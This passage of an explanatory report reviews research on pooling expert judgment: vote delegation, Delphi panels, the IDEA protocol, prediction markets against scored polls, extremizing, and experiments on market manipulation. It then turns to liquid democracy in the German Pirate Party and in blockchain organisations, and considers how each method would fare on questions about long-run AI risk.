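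Direct voting had an advantage in the box experiment because the computer drew each message independently, whereas on general-knowledge questions a misleading photograph can fool most of a group at once. But shared errors don't necessarily favor delegation over abstention. Mooers and colleagues worked through a three-person example in which the non-experts may share the same information, and found that delegation and abstention had the same best result.

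### Experts whose competence nobody can measure

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so the researchers could calculate how competent each participant was, how much weight their vote deserved and whether delegation had moved votes to more competent people. They couldn't do this for a question such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and the people delegating would have no feedback to learn from.

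The experiments suggest that delegation tracks skill and knowledge less closely as feedback becomes scarcer. Participants who knew the exact reliability of their messages delegated much less when it was high. Acquaintances, who had only a general sense of one another's knowledge, tended to delegate to people who knew more, but the correlation was weak. In the dots experiment, where people never learned whether a particular answer was correct, who delegated depended heavily on beliefs about skill and hardly at all on actual skill. Experts on long-run AI risk get even less feedback than the dots participants, who at least heard how they had scored during training. It is reasonable to expect delegation among these experts to follow reputation, though none of the experiments tested this with famous people or AI questions.

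Participants in the dots experiment also overrated the experts, even though the organisers had selected them by their recent, objective record on the same task. Someone choosing an AI expert to trust usually has to rely on job titles, citations or public profile, which are less direct evidence of good judgment about catastrophic risk. This makes AI experts easier to overrate, although it does not prove that people overrate them.

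An organiser could repeat the experiments on groups of acquaintances, this time using AI researchers who know each other and questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will pass a certain test by a certain date. This would show whether researchers know which of their colleagues to trust on short-run technical progress. It would be much weaker evidence of whether they know whom to trust on the risk of an AI takeover.

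The volunteers also had no reason to want a wrong answer. The box experiment paid everyone in the group for finding the prize, and the acquaintances had no money at stake. But AI researchers may own shares in the companies whose products they are judging, or may have spent years defending a position in public. A delegate with such an interest could use the votes she collected to push the result toward the answer she prefers, and none of these experiments measured how well voters would notice.

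## Experiments comparing Delphi panels, forecasting polls and markets

Delphi panellists each give their own judgment and may revise it after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Since the spring of 1968, when RAND began ten experiments with students at the University of California, Los Angeles, researchers have been testing whether this makes groups more accurate. The students, in groups of 11 to 30, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 general-knowledge questions. More often than not, discussing a question face to face made a group's estimate less accurate.

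### The tally of Delphi experiments

Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, reviewed later experiments comparing Delphi with other methods. Delphi did better than a plain average of independent answers in twelve studies, did worse in two, and tied in two. It did better than groups that met and talked freely in five studies, did worse in one, and tied in two.

The first count is much stronger evidence than the second. If the two methods were equally good, a given method would win at least twelve of fourteen studies by chance only 0.6% of the time, but at least five of six 11% of the time. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) removed two studies from the second count because they had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. That left three wins and one loss, and a result at least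 that good would occur by chance 31% of the time. Both counts may also overstate how often Delphi wins if researchers tended not to publish disappointing results, and neither measures how large the gains were.

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi does better than other structured methods. They also warned that the usual laboratory version differs so much from the original idea that it is hard to generalise about Delphi. RAND's own 1968 experiments, for instance, tested students instead of experts.

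### Why panellists change their answers

A Delphi panel can improve on the average of its first answers only if people who start far from the truth move more than people who start close to it. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, propose a simple model of how this could happen. Each person's second estimate is a weighted average of her first estimate and the group's median, and the weight on her first estimate is the share of the group she expects to do worse than her.

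Suppose ten people are estimating the population of London, which was about 7.8 million in 2010, and their median estimate is 6 million. Someone who said 3 million and expects four of the others to do worse gives their own estimate a weight of 0.4 and moves to 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 6, or 4.8 million. Someone who said 8 million and expects all nine others to do worse moves only to 7.8 million. The group benefits because the better-informed person was also more confident. If the second person had been as unsure as the first, she would have moved to 6.8 million, which is further from the true figure than her original 8 million.

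In the experiment, between 92 and 96 undergraduates in each of three conditions answered 16 questions twice. In one condition they worked alone, and in the other two they worked in groups of eight to ten, where they saw each other's first estimates and confidence ratings, discussed them in an online chat for 90 seconds, and answered again in private. People working alone did not improve on any question. After the chat, second estimates were significantly more accurate than first ones on 12 of the 16 questions, and they were more accurate than those of people working alone on about two-thirds. The typical error on London's population fell from 4.8 million to 2.2 million. It made little difference whether the researchers paid people for their own accuracy or for the group's.

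These are the errors of individuals, so the results do not establish that the pooled answer improved. A person who moves towards the middle of her group usually becomes more accurate even if the middle stays where it was. The spread of answers narrowed on slightly more questions than accuracy improved on. On the divorce rate for first marriages, for instance, the typical error was nine percentage points both before and after the chat. Convergence alone therefore doesn't show that a panel is getting closer to the truth.

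In a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and co-authors, participants saw one another's numbers, without reasons, over five rounds, and their groups ended up no more accurate than people working independently. Gürçay and colleagues suspected that the missing reasons helped explain this result. They cite a 1974 experiment in which Delphi groups did better with numbers and reasons than with numbers alone, but also a 2005 study by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which either kind of feedback improved accuracy. The experiment by Gürçay and colleagues can't show whether sharing reasons matters, because everyone who saw other people's numbers could also discuss them.

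Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, found that people often keep their answers after reading other people's reasons. They asked 252 people ten yes-or-no questions about the near future, then showed each person 6 to 18 answers with reasons, presented as a Delphi round. The researchers chose these answers from 30 people who had done the task earlier, always so that two-thirds disagreed with the participant. Even in the most responsive conditions, participants changed little more than one answer in ten, and changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out. Neither larger groups nor a wider variety of reasons made the revisions more accurate.

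The invented majorities make this a hard test for Delphi. Most participants were right at first on eight of the ten questions, so a real panel's majority would usually have been right too, but in this experiment everyone who started with the right answer was shown a majority for a wrong one. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people resist a majority than that listening to a real one is useless. Using pre-recorded answers does mean the design needs far fewer people. Bolger and colleagues calculate that comparing real Delphi groups of five and nine members would take 840 participants, and they note that the members of a pre-recorded panel could equally be chatbots.

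People who do revise may have reasons other than a good argument. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, concluded from research in social psychology that anonymity does not remove the pull towards consensus, and that a panellist's confident tone may reflect status rather than expertise. Panellists in three medical Delphi surveys most often said they had changed a rating because they had had time to reflect, and next most often because they had considered someone else's point of view. Those ratings could not be checked against correct answers. The undergraduates who worked alone in the 2014 experiment also had a second chance to think, but it did not help them.

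### The IDEA protocol

Some organisers let experts talk to each other between private estimates. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe one such procedure, named after its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the question and gives a first estimate privately.
2. Discuss: the experts compare their estimates and their reasons.
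3. Estimate: each expert gives a second estimate, again privately.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

In the IDEA protocol, experts discuss the question to bring out evidence that some of them had missed and to clear up different interpretations of it, but they don't have to agree on a number. Hemming and colleagues recommend the protocol for conservation and natural resource management, where decisions often rest on informal expert opinion. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) applied it in that field.

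Most of the protocol's elements predate it. Gürçay and colleagues' chat experiment used almost the same sequence, with 90 seconds for discussion. The nominal group technique, which dates from the early 1970s, also uses almost the same sequence, and Graefe and Armstrong tested it directly against Delphi.

### Four methods on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, eleven for each of four methods. Most groups had four to six members. Every group estimated the same ten percentages and received an earlier figure for each as a starting point. For example, the groups were told that 4.1% of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and had to estimate the share in 2000.

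The face-to-face groups sat round a table and agreed on answers. The nominal groups made private estimates, talked, and made private estimates again. The Delphi groups made anonymous estimates on computers in two rounds, with comments. The market groups traded play-money contracts with an automated market maker, and the last price served as the group's answer.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Improvement on the average of members' first estimates |
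|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 0.54 |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | 0.41 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | 0.17 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | not measured |

The differences in error between the four methods were not statistically significant. Delphi was significantly more accurate than the face-to-face meetings on two questions and significantly less accurate on none. The markets were significantly less accurate than the meetings on three questions and significantly more accurate on none. Only Delphi improved significantly on the average of its members' first estimates. The market figure in the last column comes from six groups, because the other five started trading without giving estimates first.

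Most of the benefit of any structured method came from combining several people's estimates. The Delphi groups' answers were 3.6 points closer to the truth than their members' first estimates. Averaging those first estimates, without a second round, would have achieved about 3.1 points of that improvement.

Several things may explain why the markets did poorly. Traders could signal that they thought a price was too low, but they couldn't say why. The researchers paid the best individual traders in each market, whereas in the other methods they paid whole groups for accuracy. Traders also rated their method the most difficult of the four. Delphi members noticed the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers.

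Eight specialists whom Graefe and Armstrong consulted beforehand expected markets to come second, after Delphi, and none expected ordinary meetings to beat any structured method. The test conditions favored meetings, since the students had no bosses in the room and mostly drew on the same general knowledge. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to have a bigger advantage where members hold different information or fear contradicting a superior. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, a study from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, where Graefe worked, also reports a field experiment on long-term forecasting problems, in which markets did as well as Delphi.

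### Markets against scored polls

A much larger experiment was part of a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started in 2011. According to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, five university groups competed on about 500 questions, such as whether a leader would stay in power or when a country would be free of Ebola. The Good Judgment Project, which won, randomly assigned its volunteers to different forecasting methods.

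*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) compares a prediction market with forecasting polls, using data from more than 2,400 people and 261 events over two seasons. Some volunteers traded in the market, which ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities directly in the polls, alone or in teams of up to 15, and competed for the best Brier scores. The comparison leaves out the superforecasters.

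Market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the polls in both seasons. But the team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, and then adjusted the result to correct its calibration. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions. Unlike the market traders, the forecasters in these polls worked in teams and could share reasons, and a statistical formula combined their answers. The result supports the combination of teamwork and statistical aggregation, but it does not show that stating a probability is better than trading on one.

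The project separated some of these effects in the tournament's third year. It required 535 market traders to state their own probability every time they placed an order, which produced prices and opinions from the same people at the same moment. The data cover 113 yes-or-no questions that stayed open for 102 days on average. The team scored them with a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier, so a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5:

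| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple mean of all stated probabilities | 0.283 |
| Mean of the most recent 20% | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |

Most of the poll's gain in accuracy came from dropping old forecasts and weighting forecasters by past accuracy. The team gave each forecaster a score between 0.1 and 1 based on their record, then raised it to the fourth power, so the best forecaster counted ten thousand times as much as the worst. A market has similar adjustments built in, because its latest price is always recent and successful traders have more to spend. Influence in this market was very uneven, with ten people placing orders for 44% of all the shares.

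The final poll figure of 0.210 is not significantly better than the market's 0.227. The difference is about the same as giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. A plain average of the price and the adjusted poll was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so traders evidently had information that the price did not reflect. However, they could see the market price when they answered the poll, and a poll run without a market might have done worse.

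Market prices were more accurate than the polls just before a question resolved, but less accurate when resolution was months away. In the team's fitted model, the two break even about three months before resolution if buyers' and sellers' best offers meet. If those offers are ten percentage points apart, as can happen when few people are trading, the break-even point is less than two months before resolution. The polls' early advantage came mostly from distinguishing better between events that would happen and events that would not. Traders' reluctance to lock up money for a long time, described earlier, did not seem to be the main cause.

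Differences between good methods are often small. *Prediction Without Markets* compared markets, polls and statistical models on several thousand sports and film results. The Las Vegas betting market was only 1% more accurate than a poll of fans at predicting American football scores, and 3% more accurate than a statistical model with three parameters. The comparison was not randomised, and fans who follow the betting odds may have repeated them in the poll.

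More recently, Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compared superforecasters with Polymarket on central bank decisions and found the superforecasters more accurate. Good Judgment sells their forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the result. The superforecasters were also chosen for their accuracy, while Polymarket is open to almost anyone, so some of the gap may be due to who took part rather than how their forecasts were combined.

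### Extremizing

The last adjustment in the table, pushing an average away from 50%, is called extremizing. The Good Judgment Project replaced a pooled probability *p* with

*p*^*a* / (*p*^*a* + (1 − *p*)^*a*)

and used *a* = 2, a value it had chosen from an earlier year's data. With that value, the formula squares the odds. A pooled forecast of 70% has odds of 7 to 3, which become 49 to 9, or 84.5%. A forecast of 30% becomes 15.5%, and 50% stays where it is.

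The reason for this is that an average ignores how much the forecasters know between them. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening before anyone investigates, and two people then find separate pieces of evidence, each of which justifies a forecast of 70%. Someone with both pieces would multiply the odds and get 84.5%, but the two forecasts still average 70%. If both people had read the same report, there would be only one piece of evidence, and 70% would be right.

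Extremizing therefore helps when forecasters have different information and do not already allow for what the others know, but it makes the pooled forecast worse when they share sources. If events with a pooled forecast of 70% happen 70% of the time, moving the forecast to 84.5% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.23 on the 0-to-1 scale. In the third-year data, extremizing improved the polls slightly and did not improve the market prices.

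For a rare catastrophe, even whether extremizing should raise or lower the pooled estimate is open to dispute. Suppose a panel's pooled estimate of some AI disaster is 5%. The project's formula lowers this to 0.28%, because 5% is below 50%. But suppose everyone would have said 1% before looking at the evidence. If two experts each moved from 1% to 5% on separate evidence, someone who knew all of it would say 21.5%. The two answers differ by a factor of almost 80 only because one extremizes away from 50% and the other away from 1%. With geopolitical questions, a forecaster can find the better rule by checking old forecasts against results.

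### Questions with quick answers

All the accuracy results in these experiments come from questions whose answers the researchers already knew or would soon learn, and most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. The adjustments that made the polls more accurate than the market depended on having those answers, because weighting people by their records or choosing an exponent for extremizing requires many scored forecasts. An organiser who polls experts about extinction by 2100 can still discard stale forecasts, but in the third-year data the poll was less accurate than the market when that was the only adjustment. The organiser could also weight the experts by the accuracy of their forecasts of short-run AI progress, assuming that skill at those forecasts carries over to forecasts of extinction.

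Delphi can run without known outcomes, and its advantage over a plain average does not depend on anyone's track record. On the almanac questions, that advantage was about half a percentage point. It could be larger among AI experts, who work on different systems, see different unpublished results and may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague in a meeting. It could also be smaller, because experts who have argued in public for years that AI will or won't destroy humanity may be even less willing to revise their answers than the student participants who kept nine out of ten and had no reputation tied to their guesses.

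## Experiments on manipulating prediction markets

People have a reason to manipulate a market price on AI risk if investors, journalists or regulators pay attention to it. An AI company might want the price to be lower than traders' honest estimate, and a campaign for a pause in AI development might want it to be higher. Either could buy contracts until the price reached the level it wanted and treat the cost as advertising. In early experiments, other traders soon reversed this kind of manipulation, but a later and much larger experiment found that its effect on prices can last for at least two months.

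### Why a false price might or might not last

Anyone who pushes a price away from the truth offers other traders a good bet, as the earlier market-maker example showed. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) describes a 2009 model by Hanson and Ryan Oprea in which a manipulator can make prices more accurate, because her losses make it more profitable for others to trade on good information.

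Traders who see a price rise may assume that someone has new information. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) models this by moving each trader's belief part of the way towards the price. Suppose a trader thinks an event has a 50% chance and a manipulator pushes the price from 50% to 55%. If she gives the price a weight of 0.4, her belief becomes 0.4 × 55% + 0.6 × 50%, or 52%. She now thinks the price is three points too high instead of five, so she bets less against it. If she trusts the price completely, she sees no error and doesn't bet against it at all.

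A manipulated price can stay wrong even if it misleads nobody. In Rasooly and Rozzi's simulations, eleven traders hold widely different beliefs and learn nothing from the price. When the price is pushed five points, they reverse only about 40% of the change, because each trader is cautious and has limited money. The reversal is larger when there are more traders or when the traders start out in agreement.

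### Manipulators in the laboratory

In a 2006 experiment, Hanson, Oprea and David Porter had participants trade an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and the other half knew the other, so their combined information was enough to identify the payout. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that depended on the median price, so they had a reason to push it up. The other traders knew the direction of the push and allowed for it, and prices were as accurate as in sessions without the bonus. In a 2007 follow-up by the same three researchers and two colleagues, manipulators earned a bonus when people watching the market guessed a particular value for the asset. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate than when there were no manipulators.

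In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) describe both of these experiments and report a third, at Chapman University, which they designed to favor the manipulator. Eight people traded shares that were equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Each received a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time, so each clue doubled or halved the odds that the shares were worth 100. If six clues pointed to 100 and two to nothing, those odds were 2⁴, or 16 to 1, and a price that reflected all the clues would be about 94.

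A manipulator also traded in 16 of the 20 rounds. She knew what the shares would be worth and held a third of all the money in the market. Regardless of her trading profits, her pay depended only on how much a group of forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong outcome.

This time manipulation worked. The correlation between the average price and the price that the clues justified was 0.69 and 0.59 in two sessions without manipulators, but 0.02 in the session with them. Extra money alone does not explain the drop, because traders in one of the sessions without manipulators had as much money in total as those in the manipulated market. Forecasters with no experience of such markets did worse than guessing, since they tended to invest in the wrong outcome.

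The manipulators also made a trading profit in almost 70% of their rounds, although they had no reason to try. This counts against the theory that manipulators lose money, but these manipulators knew the outcome, and a company or campaign trying to influence a price on AI risk would not.

Some of the information survived in the offers that nobody had yet accepted. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of bids and asks, and the balance between offers to buy and offers to sell still pointed towards the truth. The forecasters who earned most relied on this balance. A manipulator who knew that people were watching the offers could place misleading ones, but Deck and colleagues did not test this.

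Several differences in design could explain why these manipulators succeeded and the earlier ones failed. A manipulator in the 2006 experiment who paid too much for the asset lost her own money. She also had a reason to let the other manipulators pay to move the price, since they wanted the same result. At Chapman, a single rich manipulator had nothing to lose, and the other traders did not know whether she was active or whether she would push the price up or down. Deck and colleagues changed all these features together, so it is unclear which one matters most. They also used only one group of eight traders in each condition, so some of the contrast may come from who was in each group.

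### When people suspect manipulation

Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021), in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, studied the people who use prices to make decisions. They note that single-asset markets, like those in the earlier experiments, often fail to reveal what traders know even without manipulators, so they used three contracts, one for each possible state of an imaginary world. Eight traders were split into two groups. Each group knew a different false state, so together they could work out the true one.

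After trading ended, four managers looked at the transaction prices and voted on a policy. Each manager earned 400 points if the chosen policy matched the true state, lost 400 if they chose either of the other new policies, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. A manager should therefore vote for a new policy only if she is at least 62.5% sure that it is the right one. In some rounds, two traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 points if the managers chose a policy that these traders knew to be wrong. In half the sessions, the researchers announced whether a round had manipulators. In the other half, managers and ordinary traders knew only that there was a 50% chance that it did.

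The table gives the share of markets in which the contract for the true state had the highest price:

| | Presence or absence announced | Participants told only of a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 92.9% | 95.2% |
| Manipulators | 75% | 68% |

When there were no manipulators, suspicion of them made prices somewhat more erratic, but the prices still indicated the true state almost every time. The managers often failed to follow the prices and missed 37% of their possible gains. When there were manipulators, prices were still worth following. At the rates in the table, choosing the policy with the highest-priced contract would have earned about 200 points on average when the researchers announced the manipulators and about 144 when they did not, compared with 100 for the status quo. The managers earned less on average than they would have by always keeping the status quo.

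Choo and colleagues conclude that manipulators mostly obscured the truth rather than making a particular falsehood convincing. This was enough to earn the manipulators more than twice what they would have earned by leaving the market alone and letting the managers choose correctly.

### Random bets in 817 markets

Early field tests were as reassuring as the first laboratory results. In a study published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about twelve minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within about twenty minutes. Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf placed 15 bets in two linked markets on the 2000 US presidential election. They also examined historical attempts to manipulate election markets and concluded that prices had nearly always returned close to their earlier levels. But nobody knows how those prices would have moved without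 the manipulation, and 15 bets are too few to detect small, lasting effects.

Rasooly and Rozzi avoided both problems by betting at random in many markets. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they used Manifold, a site with about 10,000 active users who traded in a play currency called mana. Users could convert 100 mana into a $1 donation to charity. In each of 817 markets, they chose at random whether to push the price up by five percentage points, push it down by five or do nothing. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days. Each push cost at most 200 mana, or $2.

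Immediately after the bets, prices in the markets they had pushed up were ten points higher, relative to where they started, than in the markets they had pushed down. The gap closed slowly:

| Time since the bet | Gap between the two groups | Share of the push remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points | 100% |
| One week | 7.5 points | 75% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 69% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 56% |

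The 60-day figure is the least certain, because prices had moved for many other reasons by then. Its margin of error is about 2.6 points either way, so between about 30% and 80% of the effect could have remained, and some almost certainly did.

Busier markets resisted better. Rasooly and Rozzi split the sample in half by several measures of activity, and also compared questions that appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus with those that did not:

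| Type of market | Share of the push reversed after a week | Share reversed in the other markets |
|---|---|---|
| More trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| More traders | 33% | 17% |
| More trading since the market opened | 31% | 19% |
| More comments | 31% | 16% |

Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the usual 5% level, and busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways that matter. Still, all the differences are in the direction the model predicts. The Metaculus result suggests that traders with an independent estimate are less likely to take a false price as information. But even in the quarter of markets with the most traders (56 on average), only 37% of the push had disappeared after a week.

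The sample leaves out the markets most like a question about long-run AI risk. Many of the 817 markets concerned AI, but all were due to resolve by the end of 2025, because Rasooly and Rozzi thought that longer-running markets might be easier to move and less typical of other sites. The $2 limit also excluded many markets with prices close to 0% or 100%, which are expensive to push further. Their preregistered plan, *Experimental evidence on price manipulability* (Rasooly and Rozzi 2023), also excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, on the grounds that these might be easy to move but rarely influence the public.

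### The same test with real money

Play money might make traders careless about correcting prices. In late 2024 Manifold introduced markets in a second currency that users could exchange for dollars, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of these markets. They pushed each price up or down by four points, which cost $15.72 on average and $175 at most.

Prices were higher in the markets pushed up than in those pushed down on each of the six days with complete data. Manifold then closed most of these markets, which ended the test. Other traders reversed about 43% of the push in these real-money markets, compared with 51% in play-money markets that had also had some trading in the previous day. The experiment shows that real money does not prevent manipulation, but with so few markets the two figures are not clearly different, so it can't show whether real money helps a little.

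It is also unclear how the results apply to markets with millions of dollars at stake. Moving the price costs far more in these markets, but because reversing the move also costs more, Rasooly and Rozzi's model predicts that a price change of a given size would last longer. Other traders might also assume that an expensive bet is better informed. Rasooly and Rozzi add that a real manipulator could bet repeatedly, whereas they placed only one bet per market.

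### Changing the outcome instead of the price

All these manipulators tried to distort the market price of an outcome they could not affect. A trader can also leave the price alone and change the outcome itself. Other traders then have no error to correct, because the contract will pay the manipulator.

Dai and colleagues found strong signs of manipulation in Polymarket's five-minute bitcoin contracts. These pay $1 if bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute period is at least as high as at the start. Until August 2026, the result depended on a single reading of a price combined from many exchanges. Someone holding contracts that bitcoin would rise could buy bitcoin in the last few seconds to lift the price to its starting level or just above, and so win the payout.

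After the contracts launched on 12 February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, was about 50% higher in the last ten seconds of each period than before any such contracts existed. The increase was greatest when a small price change could decide the result. In periods when the contract was still close to even odds ten seconds before the end, the final imbalance was about 3.9 times as large as in other periods. About a quarter of the final price movement in these close periods reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that some of the trading was not a response to news.

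The team then examined the tenth of periods with the largest final bursts relative to their normal trading. When a burst went against a side priced at a 90% or higher chance of winning, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary periods. The team identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious periods over two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million.

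The profit figure is less reliable than the other findings because Dai and colleagues selected the accounts partly by their profits, so some of the owners may just have been lucky. Real news could also cause a burst of trading and overturn a likely result. The team rules out one innocent explanation, that traders were buying bitcoin to protect themselves against losses on their contracts. When a contract is almost certain to pay or not pay, its value barely changes with the bitcoin price, so traders have little to protect, and those who wanted protection would normally buy bitcoin gradually.

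The best evidence for manipulation came after Polymarket changed its rules. From 14 August, the five-minute contracts settled on an average price over 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds had only a sixth of its previous effect. The final imbalance had been 30% above its level before the contracts existed in the 79 days before the change, but was only 13% above that level in the 79 days after the rule took effect, and it was no longer concentrated in close contests. Fifteen-minute contracts, which originally settled in the same way, were also safer, with an increase of only about 7%.

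Some questions about AI have the same weakness. A company can bet on whether it will release a model by Friday and then decide the outcome itself. A contract on which model leads a ranking at noon gives developers a reason to time their entries. Averaging the ranking over a month would reduce the benefit of timing entries, but it wouldn't stop a company from betting on its own release date.

### A thinly traded question on AI risk

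Nobody can profit by arranging the outcome of a question on human extinction, so the danger is that manipulation will produce a false price. Most of the conditions that made prices easy to move in these experiments are likely to apply to such questions. Few people trade on them, and those who do disagree widely and have no settled facts to check the price against.

The rewards for correcting the price are also uneven. With Hanson's market maker, set up as before, a campaign can raise a price from 10% to 30% for $251, and a trader must commit $1,099 to bring it back to 10%. If the question is whether humanity will go extinct by 2100, that trader earns about 0.3% a year, and only if humanity survives.

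A company that wants a lower price is in a better position. It can reduce the price from 10% to 3% by committing $1,204, and if humanity survives, it gets that back plus $75. A trader who pushes the price back up to 10% pays $75 and can never collect, because that bet wins only if no one is left to be paid.

Like the Chapman manipulators, a company or campaign would care more about the audience than about trading profit, and on a thinly traded question it could easily have more than a third of the money. A deeper market would make manipulation more expensive, but would make correcting it more expensive by the same proportion. Averaging the price over time would help much less than it did for bitcoin. On Manifold, more than two-thirds of a push to the price remained after 30 days, so a monthly average would have kept most of the distortion. A better defence is to publish an independent estimate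 beside the price, such as an expert panel's, so that traders and readers can see when the two diverge. This helps only if the same company or campaign has not influenced the panel.

An interested party could also benefit from suspicion of manipulation. In the experiment by Choo and colleagues, managers often disregarded accurate prices because someone might have tampered with them. A company that disliked a high price on AI risk could, without placing a bet, point out how cheaply a campaign might have produced it. Regulators would find it hard to check whether one had. Dai and colleagues could follow every trade because Polymarket records them on a public blockchain, but the records don't show who owns the accounts or why the owners traded.

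## Delegated voting in political parties and blockchain organisations

Political parties and blockchain organisations have used delegated voting for years, and many of them keep public records of who delegated to whom. The German Pirate Party adopted a program called LiquidFeedback in 2010 to survey its members' opinions. It used liquid democracy, in which members could vote on proposals themselves or delegate their votes to another member. A delegation could cover everything, one policy area or a single issue, and members could withdraw it at any time. According to Shareable's *Liquid Democracy: The App That Turns Everyone into a Politician*, the results were only advisory at national level, where the party decided policy by paper ballot.

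### Powerful delegates in the Pirate Party

*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013. In that period, 13,836 users cast 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals and made 14,964 delegations. Most voters received no delegations, and only 38 ever had more than 100. Delegations became more unequally distributed over time. The best-known delegate was Martin Haase, a linguistics professor. In 2012 the magazine Der Spiegel reported that his vote was "like a decree", although he held no party office.

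Kling and colleagues distinguished between the results a delegate could have decided and those she actually changed. Suppose the other members cast 120 votes for a proposal and 100 against, and a simple majority wins. A delegate with 50 votes can decide the result, but she changes it only if she votes against the proposal.

The share of votes that a delegate could have decided grew roughly in proportion to her weight. On average, powerful delegates reversed the result in only about a third of those votes. Kling and colleagues conclude that these delegates used their power responsibly, perhaps because their votes were public and members could withdraw delegations immediately. But a delegate who tossed a coin would reverse half of the results she could decide, so a third shows only moderate restraint. It may not show any, since delegates who happened to share most members' views would also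 reverse few results. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018), in which Paul Gölz and his co-authors proposed letting each voter name several delegates, adds that a more even spread of power could still be desirable.

Removing all delegated votes from the count leaves 84.9% of the results unchanged. However, this calculation treats the delegating members as if they had abstained. If they had voted themselves, their votes might often have differed from their delegates' votes. Before one member delegated to another, the two had agreed on 61% of the proposals they both voted on, compared with 51% for two random members.

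Delegation also helped proposals pass. In their first votes, members approved about 80% of proposals, but those who had voted many times approved fewer than half. Proposals typically needed two-thirds support, so without delegation the platform might eventually have passed almost nothing. When Kling and colleagues included the votes that delegates cast on members' behalf, approval stayed at around 70%. The voting records don't show whether this improved the party's decisions, because the experienced members may have been right to be sceptical.

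After a party congress in 2011, members argued about whether such powerful delegates were democratic, and many stopped using the platform. The argument may not have been the main reason they stopped, because the party had been using the platform to prepare for the congress, which was now over.

### Low turnout in blockchain organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) run financial software or manage a common fund using a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger. Token holders vote on a DAO's decisions, usually with one vote per token. Many DAOs also allow proxy voting, although researchers often call it liquid democracy.

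*What Happens When Anyone Can Be Your Representative?* (Hall and Miyazaki, 2024) covers 18 DAOs with more than 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders delegated 17% of tokens to someone else. In a summary for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Hall adds that delegates voted on only 33% of proposals. If delegates of every size voted equally often, delegates would vote about 6% of all tokens on a typical proposal. The true figure is probably higher, because delegates who voted more often attracted more tokens.

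Delegated votes clustered around a few popular people. Even the most powerful delegates usually held only a small fraction of the tokens in circulation, but low turnout increased their influence. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites a finding that token holders in two large DAOs, Uniswap and Compound, used less than 10% of tokens in an average vote. At 10% turnout, a delegate with 3% of all tokens casts 30% of the votes. The review also cites average participation of 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional corporations.

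Small token holders were more likely to delegate than large ones, as supporters of delegation would hope. But people who already voted often were also more likely to delegate, so delegation mostly gave active members another option and brought in few inactive ones.

Making delegation easier seems to increase it. Hall and Miyazaki compared DAOs before and after the DAOs created websites for finding delegates, using other DAOs as a control. In a 2025 talk on liquid democracy, Hall put the increase at roughly 25%. Hall advises a16z's crypto research team, and the firm has large voting blocs in some DAOs.

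The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), a DAO that manages web names, required people to name a delegate when they claimed their free tokens. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2023) reports that in an average ballot, about 60% of ENS token holders voted or had a delegate who voted. Many of the delegates named in this way never voted.

### Separating wealth from delegation

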